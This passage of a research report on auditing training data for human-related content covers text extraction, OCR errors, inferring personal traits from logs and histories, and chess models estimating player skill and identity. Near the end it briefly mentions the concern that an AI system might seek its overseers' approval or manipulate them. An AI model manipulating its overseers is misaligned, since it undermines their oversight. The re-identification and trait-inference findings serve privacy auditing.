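|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Footer | 56% | Yes |
| Word | Header | 24% | Yes |
| Word | Footnote | 13% | Yes |
| Word | Text box | 12% | Yes |
| Word | Hidden text | 7% | No |
| PowerPoint | Speaker notes | 71% | No |
| Excel | Hidden sheet | 6% | No |
| Excel | Cell comment | 5% | No |

Speaker notes are a good reason to read the extracted text and not the original files. A physics lecturer might show a slide that contains only equations and write in the notes, "Tell the story about my supervisor's divorce here." Someone who checked the lecture by watching the slides in PowerPoint would approve it, but the note would be in the training data if markitdown extracted the text.

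Auditors who cannot get the developer's text could use an extractor that keeps as much as possible. In these tests, Apache Tika kept all the visible text in PowerPoint and Excel files and dropped only one kind in Word files. It also kept most kinds of hidden text, which is an advantage for an audit. But Tika and three of the other four PowerPoint extractors put the text boxes on a test slide in a different order from the one a reader would follow. A keyword search for "job interview" would miss the phrase if the two words were in different boxes and were separated in the extracted text.

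### Writing and documents in training images

Many models now train on images paired with captions. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on LAION-2B, a collection of nearly two billion such pairs, and found writing in 54.6% of the images. In 39% of the images with writing, the caption contained none of the words the software detected, so an audit that searched only the captions would miss them.

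That software performed poorly on images with more than about 100 words, which made up roughly 2% of the collection, or 40 million images. Letters, forms and medical records would often be among them. The share of images with writing may be lower in other collections, because LAION's developers selected pairs of images and captions using a model that gives higher scores to captions that repeat words in the picture.

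In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched for personal information in a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. They used OCR to extract text from the roughly 12.8 million images in the sample, then ran Presidio, the Microsoft tool that did badly in the multilingual test described earlier, on that text and the captions. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and 3.3 million images, and addresses in 370,000 captions and 1.4 million images. Many of these were false alarms, so the counts are rough, but they suggest that searching only the captions would miss much of the personal information. Email addresses were more common in the captions, so an auditor has to search both.

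Hong and colleagues also checked some images by eye and found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. A search for words such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae" produced 3,634 images that they could download, of which 805 showed legible résumés that did not look fake. They matched 168 of these to real people with a public profile or news coverage. Scaling up gives an estimate of between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés in the whole collection. The true number is probably higher, since the search relied mostly on English words and many people have no public profile. Some résumés gave the person's religion, disability, criminal record or children's birth dates.

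The OCR software was a weak point. On 100 images that the team had transcribed by hand, PaddleOCR found 68% of the words and Tesseract, an older program, found 18%. A résumé usually contains several relevant words, so a keyword search can still find it if the OCR misses some of them. If PaddleOCR missed each word independently, it would miss all five keywords in a résumé only about 0.3% of the time. But a blurred image can make every word unreadable at once, so the real figure must be higher.

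### Errors of optical character recognition

Researchers usually report the character error rate, which is roughly the share of characters that the software gets wrong. A keyword list depends more on the share of words with an error, and this can be much larger. If each character has an independent 4.3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in an eight-letter word is

1 − (1 − 0.043)⁸ ≈ 0.30.

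*KazakhOCR* (2026) reports almost exactly this for Tesseract on Kazakh written in Cyrillic. The test used 200 artificial images for each of Kazakh's three scripts.

| Program | Script | Character errors | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Cyrillic | 4.3% | 30.3% |
| Tesseract | Latin | 11.4% | 51.6% |
| Tesseract | Arabic | 15.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Cyrillic | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Latin | 26.4% | 57.4% |
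| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Arabic | 35.5% | 90.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images, made more character errors than Tesseract on Cyrillic but got fewer words wrong, presumably because its errors were clustered. A keyword search would be almost useless for Arabic script, where 90% of the words were wrong. Allowing for a wrong letter or two can recover some of the words. When Lin and colleagues did this, the share of caption words they found in the images rose from 15% to 30%.

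For most of the world's scripts, the errors are far worse. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2026) tested 14 OCR systems on images of text, mostly single sentences, in 158 scripts. It counted a transcription as accurate if at most 5% of its characters were wrong. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was accurate on 95.3% of the images in Latin script, 82.7% in nine other common scripts such as Arabic and Cyrillic, and 7.7% in the remaining 148. Some of those 148 are historical, but they also include Khmer, Sinhala and Ethiopic, which tens of millions of people use. Larger and newer models may do better.

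The systems seldom flagged their failures. They often produced fluent text in a script they could handle, so Gujarati could come out in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Language identification would then assign the page to the wrong language, and a translator would translate words that were never on it. A model trained on the page images might still learn the page's actual text.

Modern OCR models also guess some of the text. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) tests seven models on two scripts, including Ancient Greek, and compares their accuracy on normal text and on text with its letters or words out of order. Models that generate text directly from an image lost more accuracy on the scrambled text than traditional OCR did, which suggests that they rely partly on which wording is likely. Such a model might replace an unusual entry, such as a remark about a sleeping observer in a table of temperatures,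 with a more common one.

Extraction errors can also add human-related content to a corpus. Hugging Face warns that OCR models sometimes invent names, tables or whole pages. It found that this often happened on pages with little or no text, and it used another model to find and delete such cases. If an invented biography stays in the training text, a language model will learn from it as it would from a real one, even though the biography isn't in the original documents.

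The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (November 2026) lists handwriting among the things that document-reading models still get wrong, along with old scans, charts, dense tables and non-Latin scripts.

OCR is nevertheless becoming a normal way to build a corpus. *PubMed-OCR* (2026) describes 1.5 million pages of scientific articles whose text was extracted entirely from page images, partly to include scanned documents that parsers miss. Its developers used a single commercial OCR system, so they had no second reading that might have exposed its mistakes. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovene model whose developers already had OCR text for some of their PDFs but found it so poor that they processed the files again with newer software. An audit of the old text would not have covered the new text, even though both came from the same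 documents.

### Auditing what the model receives

The best solution is to search the exact data that the training program loads. For a text model, this takes almost no extra work because the developer has already extracted the text. If only the tokens remain, the tokenizer can usually turn them back into readable text. The auditor then doesn't need to know which extractor the developer used or what it dropped, but must repeat the audit whenever the developer extracts the text again.

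Penghui Li estimates that having a model read office documents as page images costs about 100 times as much as extracting their text. Hugging Face's OCR model read about five pages a second on one high-end GPU. At that speed, a physics corpus of 20 million pages would take about 1,100 GPU hours, which most developers could afford. CommonPool's 12.8 billion images would take about 700,000 GPU hours, more than 40 times what O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one of their models. Small web images would be faster to read than full pages. Skipping images without writing would also reduce the work, but by less than half if CommonPool has the same proportion of them as LAION-2B.

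Reading a 0.1% sample of CommonPool, as Hong and colleagues did with lighter software, would take much less compute, about 700 GPU hours at the same speed. A sample can show whether a collection has a serious problem, but the auditor still has to read the other images to find and remove the rest of the documents.

OCR also detects only text, but a photograph without text can still reveal a good deal about people. CommonPool's developers used a face detector so that its download program could blur faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random images and found 854 with human faces where the first had found none. That implies about 109 million such images in the whole collection, though most of the faces were small. Even a perfect face detector would miss images that reveal something about people without showing their faces, such as a crowd seen from behind or a kitchen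 table set for four.

The simplest option for a mathematics or physics corpus may be to train on text alone, or to remove photographs and keep only plots and diagrams. The model would lose some useful images, such as pictures of crystals or galaxies. The auditor would still have to run OCR on any plots that were kept, since people write on those too.

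## Studies that infer personal traits from logs and tables

Suppose a corpus of engineering data includes an access log from a hospital's computer system, and one line reads "uid=4471, 02:13, dx=F32.1". A search for English keywords would find no match. Doctors often write "dx" for "diagnosis", and F32.1 is the code for a moderate depressive episode in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The line means that someone opened the file of a patient with moderate depression at 2:13 a.m.

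Logs and tables can hold three kinds of information about people:

- direct identifiers, such as names, email addresses and, for anyone who has the hospital's list of users, the number 4471
- coded fields, such as F32.1, which a reader can understand only with a key
- patterns across many rows, such as a user who opens files at night for three weeks and then stops

Most tools for cleaning logs search for direct identifiers with fixed patterns, and even for these, accuracy varies widely. *SDLog* (2025) collects 41 such patterns from earlier work and compares them on the same test data. For IP addresses, which identify devices on a network, recall ranged from 0% to 99.7%. The pattern with the highest recall had a precision of only 32.5%.

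Patterns across rows are harder to find, because an auditor can read every row without noticing them. Suppose 5% of a system's users work nights, and a night worker is 10% more likely than a day worker to produce a certain kind of log entry. One such entry barely changes the odds that a user works nights, but 50 from the same user multiply those odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, which raises the chance from 5% to 86%. Real entries are not independent, so the chance would rise more slowly in practice.

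### Likes and playlists

The best-known evidence on such patterns concerns Facebook Likes, which users give to pages about bands, films or snacks. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 volunteers in the United States. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering 1 if the user had given that Like and 0 if not.

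Kosinski and colleagues then used singular-value decomposition to condense each row into at most 100 scores, based on which Likes tend to occur together. They trained simple regression models to predict traits from these scores, using what the volunteers had reported in profiles, surveys and tests, and tested the models on users left out of the training.

| Groups to tell apart | Accuracy on pairs |
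|---|---|
| African American and white users | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Users whose parents had separated before they were 21, and others | 60% |

Each figure is the chance that the model correctly tells apart one user from each group, so guessing would score 50%. It is not the share of users that the model classified correctly. Finding the members of a small group is much harder, and only 4.3% of the men in this study counted as gay. A cut-off that identified 80% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of the straight men would be consistent with the 88% in the table, but only about 15% of the men it flagged would be gay.

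Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay". The predictions relied mostly on more popular but only moderately informative pages, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". An auditor who deleted every page that mentions sexual orientation would therefore have removed little of the signal. Some links would be hard to guess. Liking "Curly Fries", for example, was among the best predictors of a high score on an intelligence test.

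Personality was harder to predict. Predicted and measured scores for openness to new experience had a correlation of 0.43, close to the 0.50 found when people took the same questionnaire twice. For satisfaction with life, the correlation was only 0.17. A later paper, *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, cites a meta-analysis that found similar correlations, from 0.29 to 0.40, between social media data and the five main personality traits.

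Music playlists also contain some information about the people who made them, though less than the title *From Beats to Breaches* implies. In that study, Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026) collected more than 10,000 public playlists from 739 Spotify users and described each with 111 numbers, such as average tempo, artist popularity and years of release. They trained several kinds of model to predict 15 of the users' traits and habits, and scored the models by F1, averaged so that each category counts equally.

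| Trait or habit | Best model | "Random classifier" |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Alcohol | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Neuroticism | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Country | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The large gap for openness may be misleading, because the baseline is suspiciously weak. Its scores were identical across test groups to two decimal places, whereas the scores of real guesses would vary. It probably gave every user the same rare answer. If openness had three levels, guessing evenly among them would score about 0.3, almost as much as the best model. The results for smoking and alcohol are more convincing, because random guessing would score at most 0.5 on average, however many categories there were.

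### Phone logs, searches and conversations

Large language models can infer personal traits from a log without training on users whose traits are known. In *LogToPersona*, Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a record of one day's activity on a phone and asked them to fill in a profile of its owner, including age, job, sleep, spending and exercise. The record included which apps the owner opened, when the screen was on and how far the phone was from home. On 500 test logs, the models' average scores ranged from 69 to 77 out of 100.

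Another language model, Gemma-4, generated all 1,600 phone owners and a log to fit each one, and the team regenerated any log that contradicted its owner's profile. A model could therefore do well by sharing Gemma-4's assumptions about how, say, a German engineer spends the day. The logs also contain notifications and the exact text the owner typed, so an ordinary English audit would probably flag many of them.

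The study also has no baseline in which a model guesses without seeing the log. Free-form answers, such as the owner's job, received credit for being close in meaning to the right answer, so a plausible guess could get a good part of the score.

Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, shows how much guessing can matter. The test had 1,515 questions with known answers about 16 invented people. Always giving the commonest answer among the other 15 people was right for 52.7% of the questions, without reading anything about the person. Al Ameen splits a reader's score into

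accuracy = L × A + G,

where L is the share of questions that the data can answer, A is the reader's accuracy on those questions, and G is the share of all questions that the data cannot answer but the reader gets right anyway. Suppose a log can answer 20 questions out of 100. A model answers 16 of those correctly and guesses 45 of the other 80. Its accuracy is 61%, but only 16 of its 61 correct answers come from the log.

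Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, had 465 people install an app on their phones that sent their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos to two Llama models. The models made five guesses about each person, and participants rated 48.8% of the guesses about them accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate.

This study has no guessing baseline either, and some guesses, such as owning a home in the suburbs, would fit much of the population. Others were specific and correct, such as an ADHD diagnosis and the name of the medicine. But the data contained a lot of readable text. In one case, a model suggested a pregnancy because the calendar had an entry with the word "Ultrasound", which a keyword list could also have found.

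In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) compared a language model's predictions with two baselines. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and used Llama 3.3 70B to remove every message in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then predicted each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. One baseline always gave the most common answer, and the other was a conventional classifier trained on word counts, topics and style. The scores are F1, with each group weighted by its size.

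| Trait | Llama 3.3 | Trained classifier | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The model that classified each message as harmless could still infer a good deal from the whole history. Some inferences were easy because Brazilians wrote in Portuguese and the filter did not target local currencies or slang. Llama was hardly better than the conventional classifier at inferring age, and it correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

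Of the Indian participants, 212 also supplied their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch histories, so Zaman and Garimella could compare four records of the same people.

| Trait | Videos watched | YouTube searches | Google searches | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Religion | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Education | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
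| Income | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Age group | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The paper gives no baselines for this smaller group, but two can be calculated. The group had 174 men and 38 women, so answering "male" every time would score 0.74, which makes the gender scores less impressive than they look. Always choosing the youngest age group would score only about 0.2, so all four records contain information about age.

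YouTube searches did best on religion because many people had searched for prayers, rituals or scriptures. A multilingual topic classifier would catch most of those searches. The list of watched videos is closer to a behavioural record, since people can watch a video without writing anything. It gave the lowest score on five of the six traits.

### Labels and prior knowledge

The models in all these studies had information that a model trained only on logs would lack. Kosinski and colleagues' model learned from thousands of users whose traits the researchers already knew, though it was not trained on text about people. The playlist models also learned from users with known traits. Llama had no such users to learn from, but it had already been trained on a large amount of text about people.

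Llama's mistakes show how much it relied on training text about people. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, and its explanations often cited questions about programming or finance. It placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain, often because they wrote fluent English or knew a lot about technology. A model trained without text about people would not have these stereotypes or associate bridal wear with gender.

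These results are good evidence that the data contain information about personal traits and that a suitable model can recover it, but much weaker evidence about what a model would learn from the same data if nobody trained or prompted it to look for traits.

One part of the Facebook study does bear on that question. The step that condensed 55,814 columns into 100 scores used no labels, only the fact that some Likes tend to occur together. Training a model to predict a user's next Like would favour learning something similar, because information about a user's tastes makes the next Like easier to predict. The model could then distinguish kinds of user without any concept of gender or politics, or even of users as people. Kumar and Garrabrant's definition of a human model includes a representation of what people tend to do, so this might count as a very limited human model. Experiments on models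 trained from scratch on behaviour are a more direct test.

### Column descriptions

An auditor who finds the hospital log can look for its data dictionary, which explains each column. It gives the meaning of "dx" and should also show whether user 4471 is the patient or the nurse who opened the file, which is unclear from the log line alone. Searching a technical corpus for the codes without this context would work badly, because "dx" is common in calculus textbooks and "f32" is a number type in the programming language Rust.

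*Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) tests several language models on finding table columns that contain sensitive personal data. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, found 94% and 97% of these columns. But their precision was only 49% and 57%, because they flagged every column that held a personal type of data, whether or not it was sensitive in that table.

A second step, where the model reconsiders each flagged column in context, largely fixed this. Qwen3 14B still found 94% of the sensitive columns, and its F1 score was about 0.88, which implies a precision of a little over 80%. The method did better than pattern-matching tools such as Presidio. An auditor looking for human-related content might leave out the second step, because a column of people's ages is human-related even when it is not sensitive.

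Such a tool would still clear the lift log described earlier, because times and floor numbers are not personal data. The auditor would have to ask whether people's actions produced the rows. The lift log records people calling the lift, whereas a thermometer can record the temperature every minute with nobody around.

Many scientific tables fall somewhere between the two. The electricity use of a laboratory building depends on its equipment, but also on when people arrive and switch on the lights. A vibration sensor in the basement may pick up footsteps. An auditor could understand the column descriptions, "time" and "kilowatts" or "time" and "acceleration", without realising that the numbers also reflect people's working hours.

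### Removing or hashing user numbers

Deleting names from a table leaves the patterns across its rows intact, as long as a consistent label still shows which rows belong together. Hashing is a common way to make such a label. A hash function turns "4471" into a string such as "a91f07" and produces the same string every time, so all the rows for user 4471 still share a label. Hashing may not even hide a short number, since anyone who knows the function can hash every number from 0000 to 9999 and look for a match.

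Kosinski and colleagues' method used only the positions of the ones and zeros in the table, so replacing every user's name and every page's title with a hash would not have changed its predictions. Llama, however, needed the titles of the videos that people had watched, and would have learned almost nothing from a list of hashes. An auditor who tested hashed data by asking a language model what it reveals could therefore conclude that the data was clean, although a model trained on it could still learn the patterns.

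Deleting the user column hides more, because nothing then shows which rows belong to the same person. But people's habits can be distinctive enough to link some of the rows again. In *Beyond Screen Time*, Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.6 million app openings by 1,972 phone users in three groups. They split each person's record into an earlier and a later half and removed the labels. Software then compared the halves by features such as the times of use and the mix and order of apps. It ranked the right person first 15% to 22% of the time. In the smallest group, of 243 people, a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time.

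This test used long records, each from one person. If many people's rows were mixed together, linking each person's rows would be harder, and a model might gain little from the attempt. Deleting the user column is therefore worthwhile when a developer wants to keep a table and does not need to know which rows come from the same person.

Removing some columns or rows is less reliable. Cecconello and colleagues deleted the features that Spotify calculates, such as how danceable a song is, and the predictions barely got worse, because the other features carried much of the same information. Alajrami and colleagues removed log entries that were nearly the same as earlier ones. This shortened the logs by 61% on average, but the scores changed little and sometimes rose. This result suggests that removing duplicates from training data, as developers often do, would not remove much information about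 people's habits.

Adding false data works somewhat better. Cecconello and colleagues added one decoy playlist to each user's account, chosen to mislead the models they were testing, and F1 scores fell by about 10% on average. In Al Ameen's experiments on invented people, decoys halved the number of correct answers from the program they targeted but did not have the same effect on a second program. A developer can't tune decoys against whatever a future model might learn, and false rows would also make the data less useful for science.

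### Aggregating rows

Replacing individual rows with totals is often enough to protect privacy, because it removes most of what the rows reveal about any one person. If the hospital publishes only the number of files that staff opened each hour, nobody can tell that one of them belonged to a patient with depression, unless the totals are very small.

An audit for human-related content has a different aim, and data can still show a group's habits when nobody in the group is identifiable. Schmitt and colleagues pooled the records of 243 Danish teenagers and counted how often they opened social media apps in each five-minute period of the week. On weekdays, use began to rise at about 6:30 and peaked just before school started at 8:00. It dipped in 90-minute blocks during lessons and rose again in the breaks. Use also peaked at 3 p.m. on Fridays, when Danish schools often hold a social event.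 The teenagers stayed up later on Fridays and Saturdays and returned to their usual evening routine on Sundays.

During part of the study, an intervention meant to discourage use cut the number of times each teenager opened the apps by about a third, but the weekly pattern looked almost the same as before. Deleting a third of the rows at random would presumably change the pattern even less.

Schmitt and colleagues could explain the peaks because they knew about Danish schools. As with the lift log, a model trained only on the totals could learn when the peaks occur without learning why.

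Less regular groups produce weaker patterns. The German participants, who were older on average and had more varied timetables, showed less structure within each day. The third group came from all over the world, and its records gave only universal time, so the daily rhythms partly cancelled out. When Schmitt and colleagues sorted 1,325 of these people into five clusters by their weekly activity, the clusters differed mainly in when people were inactive, and probably corresponded to time zones. Adding up the rows separately for each cluster would preserve much of this difference, which a single total would hide.

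Coarser totals remove more detail. Hourly counts would blur the school breaks, and daily counts would remove the nights but keep the weekends. Monthly counts would still show the summer holidays. The right level of detail depends on what the data is for. A study of a building's energy use may need only monthly totals, but training a model to predict how the building vibrates requires many readings every second.

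## Models trained only on records of human choices

Unlike the models in the trait studies, a model trained from scratch only on choices has no labelled users and no text about people to learn from. It will learn about the people who made the choices only if that improves its predictions.

### Why predicting choices rewards inferring the chooser

Suppose a game repeatedly offers the same two moves, A and B. Half of the players are cautious and choose A with probability 0.9. The other half are bold and choose A with probability 0.3. A model has to predict each player's next move from a record such as "A A B A", without being given the player's type.

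Before the first move, the best prediction for A is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

If the player chooses A, the chance that this is a cautious player rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / 0.6 = 0.75,

and the best prediction for the next move becomes

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

If the player chooses B instead, the probability that the player is cautious falls to 0.125, and the predicted probability that the next choice is A falls to 0.375. Each further A triples the odds that the player is cautious, and each B divides them by seven.

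A model that always predicts 0.6 leaves an average uncertainty of 0.97 bits about each move. One that uses a single earlier move leaves 0.87 bits, and one that knows the player's type leaves 0.68. In general,

gain from knowing the type = H(next choice) − H(next choice | type) = I(type; next choice),

where H is the average uncertainty in bits and I, the mutual information, is the amount that the type reveals about the next choice. Here the gain is about 0.30 bits. It would be zero if both types chose A equally often. A model that has to infer the type from earlier moves gains less than this, but gets closer as the record grows.

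The best prediction in this game is always 0.3 + 0.6 × P(cautious), so anyone who knows the prediction can work out the chance that the player is cautious. A model that predicts as well as possible must therefore contain an estimate of the player's type in some form, though it doesn't need a label such as "cautious".

Whether a model infers the player's type depends on how the data is arranged. If every record held a single move, the best prediction would always be a 60% chance of A, whether there were two types of player or one type that chooses A 60% of the time. If every record began by stating the player's type, the model could predict moves without inferring it. Several well-known chess models receive the players' ratings as input, so they are poor evidence on whether a model infers skill by itself.

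### A chess model's estimate of skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. The input was only the moves, in notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with no rules, commentary or information about the players. The models learned to predict the next character from a vocabulary of 32. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

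Karvonen had the players' ratings, but the models were not given them. A chess rating measures strength from past results, and on Lichess a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Karvonen trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe used activations from between turns 25 and 35, because skill is hard to predict early in a game. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% on a network of the same design with random weights.

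The random network had learned nothing, so its 69.3% accuracy shows that some signs of skill are easy to detect in the text. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) supports this with much simpler models that only count short sequences of moves. After eight moves by each side, these models sorted players into seven skill groups with up to 31.7% accuracy, compared with about 14% for guessing among equal groups. Training the network on chess games added another 21 percentage points to the accuracy of Karvonen's probe.

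A probe can also find information that a model never uses. To check for this, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. Karvonen then added this "skill vector" to the model's activations, subtracted it from them or left it out, and had the model play 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Some games started normally and others after 20 random moves.

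| Start of the game | Win rate, unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The losses in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, since many kinds of damage would make a model play badly. The rise in win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% is stronger evidence because damage would not cause it. The model probably treated the random moves as the work of weak players and predicted more weak moves. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The improvement from a normal start is small and may be partly luck, because Karvonen tried several settings and reported the best.

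The model had therefore inferred something about the players that was not stated in its training data, and it used that estimate to choose moves. A search for English keywords would have flagged nothing in those 16 million games.

Karvonen built on an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues with Othello, another board game. Their main model was trained on games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. It also learned to play legally, and probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activations. But because the moves were random, earlier moves helped predict later ones only by affecting which moves were legal, so learning about players would not have improved the model's predictions.

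An auditor would see lists of moves in both corpora. The games themselves differ, however, so the contrast is not a controlled experiment. Li's team also trained a model on 132,921 Othello games between people, but later attempts to recover the board from that model went badly, perhaps because it had too few games to learn from. A cleaner test would train one model on chess games between people and another on games that a program played at a fixed strength, then look for a skill estimate in both models.

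### Identifying individual players

Thousands of players share a rating, so a model could predict moves better still if it knew exactly who was playing. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured the gain in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*. They started with Maia, which predicts what a typical human player will do, and trained a separate copy on the games of each of 400 Lichess players. The copies predicted their own players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general version. The gain required a lot of data. For players with 40,000 games, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0%, but for players with only 1,000 games it fell from 52.7% to 49.7%.

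A few percentage points per move add up over many games. To identify an unknown player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 copies on 100 of the player's games and chose the copy that predicted the most moves correctly. This picked the right player 98.3% of the time. Accuracy was 98.9% when they used only blunders, moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The difference is two or three players out of 400, so it is weak evidence that mistakes are more distinctive than good moves. But blunders were only about 35% of moves, so they can identify a player about as well as all moves can, with far less data.

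Memorised openings did much of the work. When the team ignored the first 15 moves by each side, accuracy fell to 55%.

These copies learned only to predict moves, and identification was a by-product. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, instead trained one network to recognise players. The network turned each game into a list of 512 numbers, and training made the lists for the same player's games more similar and those for different players' games less similar. To identify someone, the team compared 100 of that person's games with 100 games from each candidate. The network picked the right player from 2,844 candidates 86% of the time, without using the first 15 moves.

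The model was just as accurate on players whose games it had not trained on. It also did not rely mainly on differences in the players' skill, since accuracy was 92.6% among players rated close to 1900. Accuracy fell to 54% with 41,184 candidates, and to 31% for top-ranked players, who were much stronger than anyone in the training data.

The method works in other games too. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) identified players of Rocket League, a video game of football played with cars, with 86.7% accuracy among 2,000 candidates. They reached 94.4% among 47,864 chess players, though all of them were in the training data. For the board game Go, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 98.5% accuracy among 200 players using 100 games from each, and 46.5% using five.

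Such figures depend heavily on what the model was trained to do. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested both of their methods on the same 400 players, leaving out the first 15 moves of each game. The network trained to recognise players was right 95.3% of the time, and the copies trained to predict moves were right 55.2% of the time. Even the copies required games already sorted by player. Karvonen's model was trained on single games without names, so its training did little to encourage telling players apart. The identification results are strong evidence that moves contain information about who played them, but they don't show that an ordinary model would learn to recognise individuals.

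An auditor can check whether a chess archive keeps usernames or stores each player's games one after another. Either makes learning individual habits much more useful to a model than it would be if the same games were in random order without names.

### Page views, purchases and browsing histories

Companies now train models on far larger records of behaviour. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes TimesFM-3, a forecasting model with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026. Its training data contains more than a trillion time points, including Wikipedia page views, Google Trends figures on how often people search for a term, and artificial series.

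A forecasting model receives a run of numbers and predicts the next ones. Views of a Wikipedia page, for example, might dip every weekend and jump when the page's subject dies. A model that forecasts such series well has to learn something about weekly routines and how fast public attention fades, even if it never sees a page's title.

Good forecasts alone do not show that TimesFM-3 has learned anything specific to people. Ebrahim and colleagues tested it mainly on 7,200 series that they generated from mathematical formulas, not from human behaviour. They also tested it on 101 real macroeconomic series from after the period its training data covers. On these, it was about as accurate as classical methods, which fit a few numbers to each series separately. Economic figures reflect much human behaviour, so if the model had learned something about people that the classical methods lacked, that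 knowledge did not improve its forecasts on this test. A test on page views might give a different result.

Records of individual shoppers give a model more opportunity to infer traits. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) trained models on anonymised product searches, views, clicks and purchases, in sequences of 256 events. Brüel Gabrielsson used about 600 training runs to derive formulas for the best model size and amount of data at a given computing budget. With ten times the computing power, the best model is about four times larger and trains on about 2.4 times as many events. The best model at the largest budget had 216 million parameters and trained on 7.7 billion events.

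Larger models evidently keep finding patterns that smaller ones miss, but these patterns may not be about the shoppers themselves. A model can learn that people who buy a printer soon buy ink without learning anything about who they are. It can also learn that a certain run of purchases usually means a new baby. Both patterns improve predictions of the next event, which is what Brüel Gabrielsson measured. A probe like Karvonen's could help distinguish the two kinds of pattern, given reliable information about the shoppers to test it against. An ordinary audit would detect at least some of this data, because each event comes with a written description.

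The browsing data of the advertising company Teads is closer to a pure record of behaviour. In *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web*, Vernier, Barlier and colleagues (2026) describe each event as three codes, which record the publisher, the advertiser, and whether the user saw the advertisement, clicked on it or went on to do what the advertiser wanted. The model learned by filling in missing codes and by matching the earlier part of a user's history to the later part, in batches of 1,024 users.

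This second task resembles player identification, but uses browsing instead of chess. It rewards a model for learning anything about a user that stays the same over time, such as an interest in football or a habit of browsing at work. Vernier and colleagues then used the model to help predict clicks, and the click rate rose by 2.13% in a live test, so the model had learned something useful about users. The work on Facebook Likes makes it plausible that this included their age or religion, but click rates cannot confirm it.

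### Whether a skill estimate is a model of people

Karvonen's skill estimate fits Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition of a human model. But they worried mainly that a system might aim for its overseers' approval or manipulate them, and knowing how well someone plays chess is little help with either. Karvonen's results therefore don't settle whether chess games belong in a restricted corpus.

One argument for excluding the games could be that skill is only the easiest trait to test for, because websites publish ratings, and that training favours any trait that helps to predict choices. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess model that also predicts how long people think and when they resign, which seem much closer to psychology than a rating does. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones.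 It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in only 0.1% of the others. However, Allie was not trained only on records of choices, since it also received the players' ratings and started from the weights of GPT-2, a language model.

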